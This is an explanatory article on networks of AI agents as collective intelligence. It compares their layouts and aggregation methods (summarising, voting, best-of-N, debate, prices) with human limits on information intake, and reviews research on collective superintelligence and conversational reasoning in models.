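# Networks of AI agents as a collective intelligence, and how their decisions differ from one person's

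## What a network of AI agents is, and how much one person can take in

A network of AI agents is a group of programs that work on a problem and produce one result, by exchanging information or through a rule or process that combines their outputs. Each program, or agent, runs on a language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent works on a task over many steps and can use tools, for instance to search the web, open files or run code. Computer scientists studied coordination among programs long before language models existed. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes how that research now extends to agents built on language models.

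A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at one time. An agent's instructions, the documents it has opened, messages from other agents and its own notes so far must all fit in this window. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words. Text outside the window has no effect on the agent's next step unless the agent fetches it again.

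### Three layouts on one task

Suppose a health office wants to find out which food made a group of people ill in the same week. It has 120 interviews with them, each about 500 words long, for a total of about 60,000 words, or 80,000 tokens.

In the simplest layout, agents make independent attempts at the same task. Five agents each read the whole file and name a food without seeing one another's answers, and a program takes the most common answer. If a laboratory can check the suspected foods, the office can instead keep whichever answer passes. Such a test outside the agents is called a verifier, and keeping the highest-scoring of N attempts is called best-of-N. The five attempts give the office more chances at a right answer, but the agents together have taken in only the same 60,000 words that each of them read, because nobody divided the file.

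In another layout, an agent called the orchestrator divides the work among other agents and combines their results. It gives 30 interviews to each of four workers. Each worker returns a half-page summary, and the orchestrator decides from the four summaries without reading any interviews. Suppose the cause is a brand of bagged salad that two or three people in each batch mention in passing. A worker that finds two mentions in 30 interviews has little reason to include them in its summary, and if all four workers leave them out, the orchestrator won't see any mention of the salad.

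A flat team has the same four batches, no agent in charge, and a shared message board. One agent posts that two of its patients ate bagged salad. The others read the post and go back to count such patients in their own batches, which brings the total to ten. The drawbacks are that every agent has to read the posts, which take up room in its context window, and that a mistaken post reaches everybody as fast as a useful one.

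In the network science vocabulary that Hemmatian and colleagues set out, the agents are nodes and the connections that carry their exchanges are edges. Agents making independent attempts have no edges between them. An orchestrator is a hub connected to every worker, and a message board that everyone reads comes close to a fully connected graph, where every node links to every other. Working systems often mix the three, and they also differ in how they combine many outputs into one answer, for example by voting.

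One agent could have read the file of 120 interviews alone. A file of 12,000 interviews would run to eight million tokens, eight times what a million-token context window holds, so either several agents would have to divide it between them, or one agent would have to read it in portions and rely on its notes.

### Collective intelligence, and the attempt to measure it

Hemmatian and colleagues use "collective intelligence" to mean a group's ability to solve a broad range of problems and to keep performing as its environment changes. Researchers also use the term more loosely, for any case in which a group does better than its members could alone. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) distinguish it from the wisdom of crowds, in which people judge independently and their judgements are combined using a statistic such as the average. They say collective intelligence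 in the narrower sense requires members to interact and adjust to one another, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about the boundary. By this criterion, the five independent attempts above are a crowd, and only the other two layouts could have this narrower kind of collective intelligence.

The best-known measurement of collective intelligence comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), who applied the logic of intelligence testing to groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, g. Woolley's team put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups a mix of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, joint moral judgements and negotiation over scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single statistical factor, which the team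 named c, accounted for just over 40 per cent of the variation in scores and helped predict how a group would do on a later, more complex task.

Surprisingly, c did not correlate strongly with the average intelligence of a group's members or with that of the most intelligent member, as Cui and Yasseri report in their review. It did correlate with the members' average social sensitivity, how evenly they shared the talking, and the proportion of women.

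Other psychologists have contested both claims. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed published data and judged the support for one general factor weak. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no support for a benefit from turn-taking or from the number of women. But Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which was predicted better by how a group worked together than by its members' individual skill. It seems safe to say that groups differ in ability, but it is still unclear how much of the difference in human groups comes from the group itself and how much from the people in it. The same question applies to groups of agents.

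### The rate at which a person takes things in

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used this unit to compare many kinds of human performance and arrived at about 10 bits a second. Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is two words or ten characters a second. A random letter would carry nearly five bits. English is so predictable, though, that each further character settles only about one bit of uncertainty:

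2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one out of 1,000.

People take in information slowly even when they only have to look, so slow fingers do not explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it, so looking can be timed separately from moving. One record holder looked for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has around 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. The rates for the other activities that Zheng and Meister collected fall between about 5 and 50 bits a second.

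| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Ten bits a second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. Several everyday activities run at three or four times that rate, but the difference is small compared with the inflow from the senses. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones of one eye about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister divide the sensory rate by the behavioural one and get roughly 100 million to one. Other estimates differ a good deal in detail, but they also imply that nearly everything that reaches the eye goes unused. *The restless brain*,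 a review of the brain's intrinsic activity, gives about 10 billion bits a second arriving at the retina, a million leaving it through the optic nerve, and 100 or fewer for conscious awareness. Zheng and Meister give up to 100 million for the optic nerve.

Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to a switch from parallel to serial processing. The retina processes a whole scene at once, but thinking appears to follow one strand at a time. A listener at a party follows one conversation, and even a chess grandmaster examines candidate moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second. He calls their inability to do this a deep mystery. A thousand agents can at least run a thousand strands in parallel, though this leaves open how well the results combine.

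### What critics dispute in the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the count leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. He and Pruszynski have since published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second" (2025). *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts* (Cook, 2026) cites this reply as a sign of resistance to the original claim.

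Zheng and Meister did consider one kind of unconscious intake, the possibility that the images crossing the retina all day leave a mass of detail in the brain below awareness. They take the case of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. If the kittens learned perfectly that edges now fell within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, they acquired about two bits. This is a fair answer to the idea of hidden visual learning, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about the control of muscles.

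Another difficulty is that the measured rate depends on what one counts, even when the speaker is doing the same thing. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) collects estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second if one counts its sounds and about 13 if one counts its words.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the measurements and asks what they measure. The method counts a difference in behaviour only if it changes the outcome of the task, so hitting a key harder adds nothing. It therefore captures the slowest and most compressed layer of behaviour, the choice of what to do next. The data also come from people acting through their hands and voices, so they don't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Jiang treats the size of any such stream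 as an open empirical question. A few bits can also achieve a lot, because people who share a language and a history can use a short sentence to call up knowledge that neither has to transmit.

The control of walking is not relevant to someone reading a file and reaching a decision, and even Sauerbrei agrees that the rate for conscious work is very low. But an agent's tokens can't be divided directly by a person's bits, because the 10 bits count information the person uses, while a token count includes all the text that goes in, used or not. Jiang draws the same distinction for brain implants, which may record an enormous volume of signals but yield little that is relevant to the task.

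### Memory, reading and bounded rationality

Brysbaert (2019) reviewed 190 studies and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a person would need a little over four hours to read the 120 interviews and about 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks, to read the 12,000 interviews. Reading the million tokens that one agent can hold in its context window at once would take about 52 hours.

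The reader also has to remember what she reads. *Artificial Stupidity* cites Miller's estimate that working memory holds 7 ± 2 items, though Cowan (2001) argued that the number is nearer four when people cannot rehearse or group the material. An expert may store a whole familiar pattern as one item, so the limit is on how many separate things a person can relate to each other at once. Under Hick's law, which *Artificial Stupidity* also cites, the time needed to make a choice grows in proportion to the uncertainty among the alternatives. Notes and files help with some of these limits, but the reader could still easily miss the ten mentions of salad scattered over 120 interviews.

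Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, built a theory of decisions on such limits. In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), he argued that people lack the information and computing power to compare every option, which economists of his day assumed they could do. Instead, people search until they find an option that is good enough. He later called this satisficing, and the wider idea is known as bounded rationality. It applies to AI agents too, because an agent with a finite context window and a finite budget also stops before it has compared every option, though its limits differ from a person's.

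### Two comparisons

One can compare a network with a person, or with a single agent that has the same resources. Suppose four agents find the salad in ten minutes and an epidemiologist needs two days. This comparison shows that the network is faster than she is at this task, and perhaps more thorough, but not whether using four agents helped. One agent could have read all 80,000 tokens alone, with every mention of salad in the same context window. A single agent already has most of the advantages over a person in reading speed and in the amount of text held at once, so a network has them even if its members work together badly.

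To learn what the organisation of the network adds, the office has to give one agent the four agents' combined budget and compare the results. Researchers call this a matched budget. They have to say whether they matched tokens, model calls, money or elapsed time, because setups that are equal on one measure can differ on another. A single agent that reads 12,000 interviews in portions may use no more tokens than a team and still take many times as long.

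Comparing a team of agents with a single agent also doesn't show how either compares with a person. At equal cost, a team may beat the single agent on a task where both do worse than a competent person, or lose to it on one where both do much better. Research on human groups has the same gap. When Cui and Yasseri write that collective intelligence has repeatedly surpassed that of any individual contributor, they are comparing the group with its own members. A member given the whole group's working hours would be harder to beat.

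## How a network combines what its members know

Five hundred agents can read a lot at once, but whoever asks them a question usually wants one answer. Aggregation is the rule or process that turns many outputs into one. Most systems use one of the methods below, or several in sequence. The methods differ mainly in what each agent passes on, and information that an agent doesn't pass on has no effect on the result.

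| Method | What an agent hands over | How the answer comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising upward | A summary of its share of the material | An orchestrator decides from the summaries |
| Majority vote | One answer | A program takes the most common answer |
| Best-of-N | One complete attempt | A verifier scores the attempts and the highest score wins |
| Debate in rounds | An answer with reasons, then revisions | Usually a vote after the last round |
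| Shared board or files | Findings and questions as they arise | The agents converge, or one of them writes up the answer |
| Price or weighted forecast | A trade, or a probability | Trading settles on a price, or a formula averages the probabilities |

### Dividing the material and summarising upward

Suppose a medicines regulator has 10,000 reports on patients who took a new drug, and each report is 5,000 words long. At Brysbaert's average reading speed of 238 words a minute, one person would need about 3,500 hours to read them all, or nearly two years of full-time work.

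The same text comes to about 67 million tokens. If 500 agents share it equally, each gets 20 reports, or about 133,000 tokens, which fits in a context window of a million tokens. Each agent writes a 500-token summary. The orchestrator reads all 500 summaries, which total 250,000 tokens, and makes the decision. If the summaries did not fit in its context window, other agents could first summarise them in batches.

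The orchestrator has read one token for every 267 in the reports. The summaries average 25 tokens, or about 19 words, per report. That may be enough to convey what most of the reports have in common, but suppose that 200 of the 10,000 mention a slight tremor in the patient's hands. If the regulator distributes the reports at random, about 334 agents will have no report of a tremor, 136 will have one, and 30 will have two or more. As with the bagged salad, an agent that finds a single case has little reason to pass it on. If agents mention only symptoms that appear in at least three of their reports, the tremor will appear in three or four of the 500 summaries, and the orchestrator will probably take it for chance. The network can miss the pattern without any agent making a mistake, because no agent sees all 200 mentions together.

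More layers of summarising make the loss of detail worse. The news-monitoring system described in *ORACLE* (2025) prompts a language model at its first level for factual reports with names, dates and figures. At the second level, it prompts for overarching patterns across those reports, which leaves out much of the detail by design. Language models also lose material for reasons unrelated to its importance. Many skip the middle of a long source, and according to *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), attempts to fix this by summarising in layers have had mixed success.

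Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-RAG*, measured how much answer quality can fall when documents are divided among agents. They used 102 questions about sets of financial reports or academic papers, with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of documents per question. A coordinator listed the facts to extract, one agent searched each document for them, and a stronger model combined the findings. The agents scored 58.1 out of 100, while a single model with all the documents in its context window scored 68.0. Dividing the work cost only 38 per cent as much, and it scored far higher than the usual shortcut of retrieving the most relevant-looking passages from the whole collection, which scored 33.0. Some of the ten-point loss may come from using a cheaper model to search the documents. However, the findings always fitted into one window, so the test did not measure the further loss from summarising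 summaries.

Akay and colleagues also review earlier work on how such systems fail. A passage in one agent's share may make sense only alongside a passage in another's, and two shares may contradict each other. Ou and Lapata (2025) found that merging summaries in layers can amplify hallucinations (statements the source does not support). To counter this, they put relevant parts of the original text back in when merging.

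### What a second look can recover

If the regulator suspects a tremor, it can recover the 200 mentions. It asks the agents whether the patient in each report had a tremor, and an ordinary program counts the answers.

The program matters because language models are poor at counting across a long text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that required them to classify many items in a long input and tally the results. Most models scored below 50 per cent at 128,000 tokens, about the size of one agent's share in the example. They failed at picking out the relevant items and adding them up, not at labelling single items. Bertsch and colleagues note that a system could in theory solve the synthetic part of the test by labelling each item separately and leaving the count to a program.

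Such a count is only as accurate as the labels. Suppose the agents recognise every real tremor but also report a tremor in 1 per cent of the other 9,800 cases. The program then counts 298 tremors instead of 200. Rereading those 298 reports adds about two million tokens to the 67 million that the agents had to reread to answer the question.

A targeted question requires somebody to suspect the tremor beforehand. The regulator could avoid this by having every agent use the first pass to list every symptom it finds, with the report's number, and having a program add up the lists. But someone would still have to know to list symptoms, and a pattern in something else, such as the prescription dates, would go unnoticed.

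Some information can't be divided into separate items. For another part of their test, Bertsch and colleagues used transcripts of a role-playing game in which the players may return to an event much later or revise what happened. Labelling each line separately isn't enough to answer questions about such a text.

Other systems keep the source available so they can return to it. *Nomad* (2026) describes a research pipeline that draws themes from short highlights, then adds detail from the full reports because the highlights lack supporting context. The pipeline adds the shortest reports first until the token budget runs out, so it is most likely to omit the long ones.

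In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole text outside the context window, and the model writes code to search it, split it and call itself on the pieces. The method handled inputs more than ten times as long as the context window. With GPT-5, it beat compaction, in which a model condenses earlier text to free up room, by a median of 26 per cent across the benchmarks. This is consistent with condensing losing important information, though the two methods differ in other ways too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the same cycle of splitting, asking and combining also suits searches through millions of tokens and audits of large programs. However, in a reproduction with two other models, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports redundant calls that sharply increased waiting times and token use.

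A designer can estimate how much information summaries lose before relying on a system. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) proposes drawing questions from the source, answering them from both the source and its summary, and checking how often the answers agree. The result depends on the questions, however, so if none covers tremors, a summary that omits them will not score lower for it.

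### Majority vote

A vote suits a different situation, in which every agent has seen the same material and proposes an answer. The mathematical case for it goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, sets out its assumptions:

- The group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and the majority wins.
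- Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- The voters are independent, so that one voter's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is.

The theorem concludes that the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd numbers, to rule out ties), and that this probability approaches 1. For n voters, it is the sum of the chances of every possible winning count:

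P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
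|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The effect of adding two voters to a group shows why the direction depends on p. They can change the outcome only if the margin was a single vote. In that case, they correct a wrong decision if the deciding vote was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p) × p². They overturn a right decision if the deciding vote was right and both of them are wrong, which has probability p × (1 − p)². At p = 0.6 these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the new voters help more often than they hurt. At p = 0.4 the two probabilities are reversed, so adding the voters makes the group less accurate.

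The theorem's least believable claim is that a large enough group is nearly certain to be right, and *Jury Theorems* rejects it for realistic groups. Adding jurors won't help a jury reach the truth if they all heard the same convincing liar. Secret ballots don't make votes independent, because voters who share evidence also share its errors, and agents that run on the same model share much more than evidence.

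The assumption of equal ability also matters. Suppose one agent is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent. A majority vote of the three is right only 79 per cent of the time, so the office would do better to follow the strongest agent alone, if it knows which one that is.

An agent that is right 60 per cent of the time may be nearly always right on easy questions and nearly always wrong on hard ones, and a vote settles each question separately. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, sorted the questions of a benchmark by how often one language model solved them. Single answers were right 94 per cent of the time on the easy questions and 8 per cent on the hard ones. More votes make a correct result more certain on easy questions, but they help on a hard one only if the wrong answers are so scattered that the right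 one is still the most common. Wunderlich and colleagues found that the gain from voting over repeated answers levelled off at around ten answers.

A vote discards each agent's reasons and confidence. It is also the wrong method when the relevant information is split among the agents. If only one agent in 500 has the report that settles the question, the others outvote it 499 to 1.

### Best-of-N and the verifier

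Best-of-N needs only one agent to succeed. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 50 agents each independently have a 5 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of them is right is 92 per cent. A majority vote among the same agents would almost never produce the right answer.

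The 92 per cent is the chance that at least one of the 50 answers is right. On average, two or three are right, so someone who picks one at random is right 5 per cent of the time, the same as with a single attempt. The verifier picks out a right answer if there is one. In mathematics a proof checker can do this, and in programming a timing run can show which version of a program is fastest. The regulator has no comparable test for whether the drug causes tremors.

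An unreliable verifier reduces the benefit sharply. Suppose it passes every right attempt but also 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Then for every 100 attempts, about five right and nine or ten wrong ones pass, and a random choice among them is right about 34 per cent of the time. Going from 50 attempts to 500 hardly changes this figure, because the right and wrong answers that pass increase in about the same proportion.

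The formula can also overestimate success when p is an average over many problems. If the agents solve half of the problems with probability 0.1 per attempt and can't solve the other half at all, the average is still 0.05. With fifty attempts at each problem, they solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50 per cent overall instead of the 92 per cent given by the formula.

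Where no verifier exists, designers often have another language model judge the attempts. *When Agents Disagree* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the judge works from the same reasoning as the agents and may repeat their mistakes. It also cites evidence that these judges favour longer answers, their own answers and answers in certain positions. Even with a perfect verifier, best-of-N keeps only one attempt. If one agent solves only the first half of a problem and another only the second, both attempts fail because best-of-N cannot combine them.

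### Debate in rounds

In a debate, each agent first answers alone. It then receives the other agents' answers with their reasons and writes a new answer, and this repeats for a fixed number of rounds. In the version Wunderlich and colleagues tested, a vote after the last round decides the final answer. Unlike in a plain vote, an agent that has overlooked a step can find it in another agent's answer.

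Debate takes a lot of reading. If each of four agents writes 1,000 tokens and reads all four answers, the group reads 16,000 tokens in a round. With 500 agents, each has to read 500,000 tokens and the group reads 250 million, nearly four times the length of the regulator's 10,000 reports. The total grows with the square of the number of agents, so debates stay small. In Wunderlich and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy rose with the number of agents up to four and then fell, and two rounds gave the best result.

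In a related design, mixture-of-agents, several models each propose an answer, a second layer of models reads the proposals and writes improved ones, and after the last layer a single model combines that layer's answers. Each layer sees only the layer before it, so the amount of text a model has to read doesn't grow with the number of layers, whereas in a debate it grows with every round because the agents keep the earlier exchanges.

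In both designs, only the agents' first answers are independent. The agents may then agree because one of them is right or because a confident mistake has spread, and the final vote looks the same in either case. Chen and colleagues also cite an analysis in which a simple majority vote produced much of the benefit that others had credited to debate.

### A shared board or shared files

The tremor in the regulator example, like the bagged salad, is more likely to be noticed on a shared board than in the summaries. One post about it can prompt the other 499 agents to check their own reports for it, which the regulator would otherwise have had to ask them to do.

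This still depends on agents posting what they notice. An agent that leaves a single tremor out of its summary will probably leave it off the board too, unless it is instructed to post minor oddities. If all 500 agents post them, the board becomes too long for any agent to read in full, so they have to search it. A search for "tremor" may miss a post about shaky hands. Agents also need to name the source of each post, because ten posts that repeat one report can look like reports about ten patients.

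Shared files preserve more than a message board does. If an agent doubts a post, it can open the report behind it, which an orchestrator with only summaries can't do. So no information has to be lost, though most agents will never see most of it.

*Jury Theorems* treats each member's judgement as the product of the sources that reached that member, and deliberation as the spreading of sources among members. In the ideal case, every source reaches everyone. Each member then has more sources to judge from, but the members also become more alike. Groups whose members start with different sources can gain the most from deliberation. Five agents that have all read the same file have few sources to exchange, and a vote without deliberation at least keeps their judgements separate.

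### Prices and weighted forecasts

In each of the methods so far, somebody collects the outputs or everybody can look at them. Prices combine what people know without either. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued against central economic planning on the grounds that the facts a planner would need never exist in one place, because people hold them in scattered and often contradictory pieces.

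Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but his case rested on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. Such facts change daily, and a central board would get them as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality. The decision may depend on those differences. So the person on the spot has to decide, and the problem becomes how to tell that person enough about everybody else.

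Hayek argued that prices combine people's knowledge with very little communication, because a price shows how scarce a good has become without showing why. Suppose a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for it. The price rises, tin users use less, and makers of substitutes see more demand. Hardly any of them know what caused the change, and they don't need to. Hayek admitted that these adjustments are never perfect and that they work less well when prices are rigid.

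An orchestrator with 500 summaries is in much the same position as Hayek's central board. It loses the tremor in the way he described, because each summary leaves out small differences that would have mattered together. The shipper's knowledge may never be written down, whereas agents can easily copy a report exactly and send it anywhere. But the orchestrator still can't take in all the reports at once, because 67 million tokens don't fit in a context window of one million.

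Designers can use a market price directly by letting agents trade a contract that pays 1 if a claim turns out true and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.70 then serves as a 70 per cent probability that the claim is true. This requires that somebody has already framed the question, that an outcome will settle it, and that the agents' later influence depends on their gains and losses. The price also leaves out the reasons behind it. If the regulator learns only that there is a 70 per cent probability that the drug causes tremors, it can't tell doctors which patients to watch.

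In a weighted forecast, each agent states a probability and a formula averages them. This keeps the agents' confidence, which a vote discards. Suppose two agents give a 45 per cent chance that a drug causes a patient's tremor, and a third, which has found a clear pattern in the doses, gives 95 per cent. The agents would vote no by two to one, but their plain average is 62 per cent, which is above half and so counts as a yes. If the third agent is merely overconfident, though, the average gives the wrong answer where the vote would have been right.

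Weights are meant to deal with this, and the obvious way to set them is from a record of past forecasts. Chen and colleagues tried to do without one, using invented medical cases with 49 possible diseases. Five agents each estimated the probability of every disease from the symptoms. The system also worked in reverse, estimating how likely each disease was to produce the symptoms and converting the result with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Agents whose forecasts were closer to this reverse estimate got more weight. In the best version, the reverse estimate was also included in the final result with a small weight. That version beat the voting and judging methods they compared it with, most clearly on cases where the agents disagreed, even though the reverse estimate was often the weakest forecaster when used alone. However, the cases came with a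 closed list of diagnoses, and a regulator looking for an effect nobody has named has no such list.

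## The view that the next great gain in intelligence will be collective

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who belong to a Google research team, expect the next great gain in intelligence to come from a society of people and AI agents, which would grow more like a city than like one mind. Many other forecasts about AI end with a single mind that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses humanity, a view the three researchers call "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

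Evans and his co-authors argue mainly from history. In their account, no earlier leap in intelligence came from better individual brains. Primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people pass on what they knew, so nobody had to rediscover it all, a process the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate work for longer than any one participant could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy. They conclude that the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe.

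Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, made a similar argument in June 2025 in the Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. People in the Stone Age had the same anatomy as people today but built no reactors or semiconductors. Brown attributed the difference to thousands of years in which billions of people cooperated and competed. He called present AIs "kind of like the cavemen of AI" and said that billions of them, given a long time to build a civilisation, could produce things far beyond what is possible now.

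The comparison usefully holds the brain constant. But a language model, unlike a caveman, has already learned from much of what civilisation wrote down, so it may already have some of the gain that people got from civilisation. Agents mainly lack a way to add to that gain. Brown complained in the same interview that a model will spend ten minutes on a task and then another ten on a very similar one, like a genius who is always on the first day of the job.

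He also gave a reason to doubt that competition alone would be enough. Programs became superhuman at Go by playing against themselves. In two-player games like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this training leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Elsewhere it has no such guarantee and can produce very odd behaviour. Brown wouldn't say how OpenAI meant to proceed. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other.

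### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. Existing systems include today's human groups, so the threshold is high. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that corporations come closest, but Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than they are.

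Bostrom distinguished a collective superintelligence from a speed superintelligence, which does what a person does but faster, and from a quality superintelligence, which does things people can't do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises his view that a collective is best at tasks that split into parts, and that adding members or organising them better can improve it. Bostrom described a collective superintelligence as possible but didn't predict that it would come first. He thought any of the three could eventually lead to the others.

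One objection in the guide is that a sufficiently fast single mind could do anything a collective can. It wouldn't have to divide the task or exchange messages, and it could try different approaches one after another. This seems right if such a mind is available. But a developer who can't make one agent run 10,000 times faster may still be able to start 10,000 agents.

### Copies and institutions

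Unlike people, agents can also copy themselves. Evans and his co-authors describe an agent that responds to a hard problem by starting new copies, giving each a subtask and recombining the results. A copy that gets stuck can start its own group, which dissolves once the group has solved its part. In the regulator's case, one agent might start a copy for each organ system, and the copy that finds a tremor might start others to compare doses.

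Much of the essay concerns how to organise such a society. The main way to make a model behave as people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and developers train it on those judgements. The essay compares this to a parent correcting a child and argues that it can't scale to billions of agents. It proposes "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Agents would need similar roles, and people would hold some of them. Agents would also need to check one another, so a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for unequal effects on different groups.

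Evans and colleagues, who published the essay in *Science*, add that researchers have studied team size, hierarchy and disagreement for a century and that almost none of this work has been applied to AI reasoning. The essay has no measurements of a network organised the way it recommends. Its experimental support comes from an earlier study that two of its authors helped to write.

### An argument inside one model

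That study is by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. It concerns reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same two families. A further model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the working and counted four conversational behaviours:

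- Question and answer: the text poses a question and later answers it.
- Perspective shift: the text moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- Conflict of perspectives: the text disagrees with or corrects something earlier, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- Reconciliation: the text combines views that had conflicted.

Longer reasoning has more room for all of these behaviours, so the comparison adjusted for length. DeepSeek-R1 was still more likely than its ordinary counterpart to show a behaviour repeatedly. The difference was 35 percentage points for question and answer, 21 for perspective shifts and 19 for reconciliation. For QwQ-32B, the differences across all four behaviours ranged from 29 to 46 points. DeepSeek-R1 also used these behaviours more on harder problems.

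The judging model agreed fairly well with a human rater, with scores from 0.63 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues also asked it to divide a model's reasoning among distinct voices, and it found five in one chemistry solution, including a sceptical checker. When they tested this ability on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, the judge assigned 82 per cent of the text to the right speaker with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. This shows that the judge can tell real speakers apart, but it doesn't establish that a model's reasoning contains separate speakers.

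The team also intervened in a model to test whether these behaviours cause right answers, which counting them can't show. They used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. A sparse autoencoder separated the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. The team chose a feature that is active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation. They strengthened it at every token while the model solved Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

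| Surprise feature | Correct answers on 1,024 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Suppressed | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

All four conversational behaviours became more common when the team strengthened the feature and less common when they suppressed it.

The doubling in accuracy comes from one feature that the researchers had selected. Their test of 300 randomly chosen conversational features is a better guide to the effect of conversational style in general. These raised accuracy by only about four percentage points more than random features unconnected with conversation. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle, which would help in Countdown whether or not the working resembled a conversation. Kim and colleagues found in a statistical analysis that checking and three related strategies accounted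 for less than half of the effect, and they interpret the rest as a direct benefit of the conversational feature.

In another experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflicts became more frequent, although nothing rewarded them directly. Reconciliation hardly increased. The team also prepared some models with sample dialogues between two to four invented characters, and others with single-voice solutions to the same problems. Early in the training that followed, the Qwen models prepared on dialogues reached 38 per cent accuracy, compared with 28 per cent for those prepared on single-voice solutions. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent at a later stage. But a Qwen model with no preparation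 eventually caught up with the one prepared on dialogues, so for that model the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

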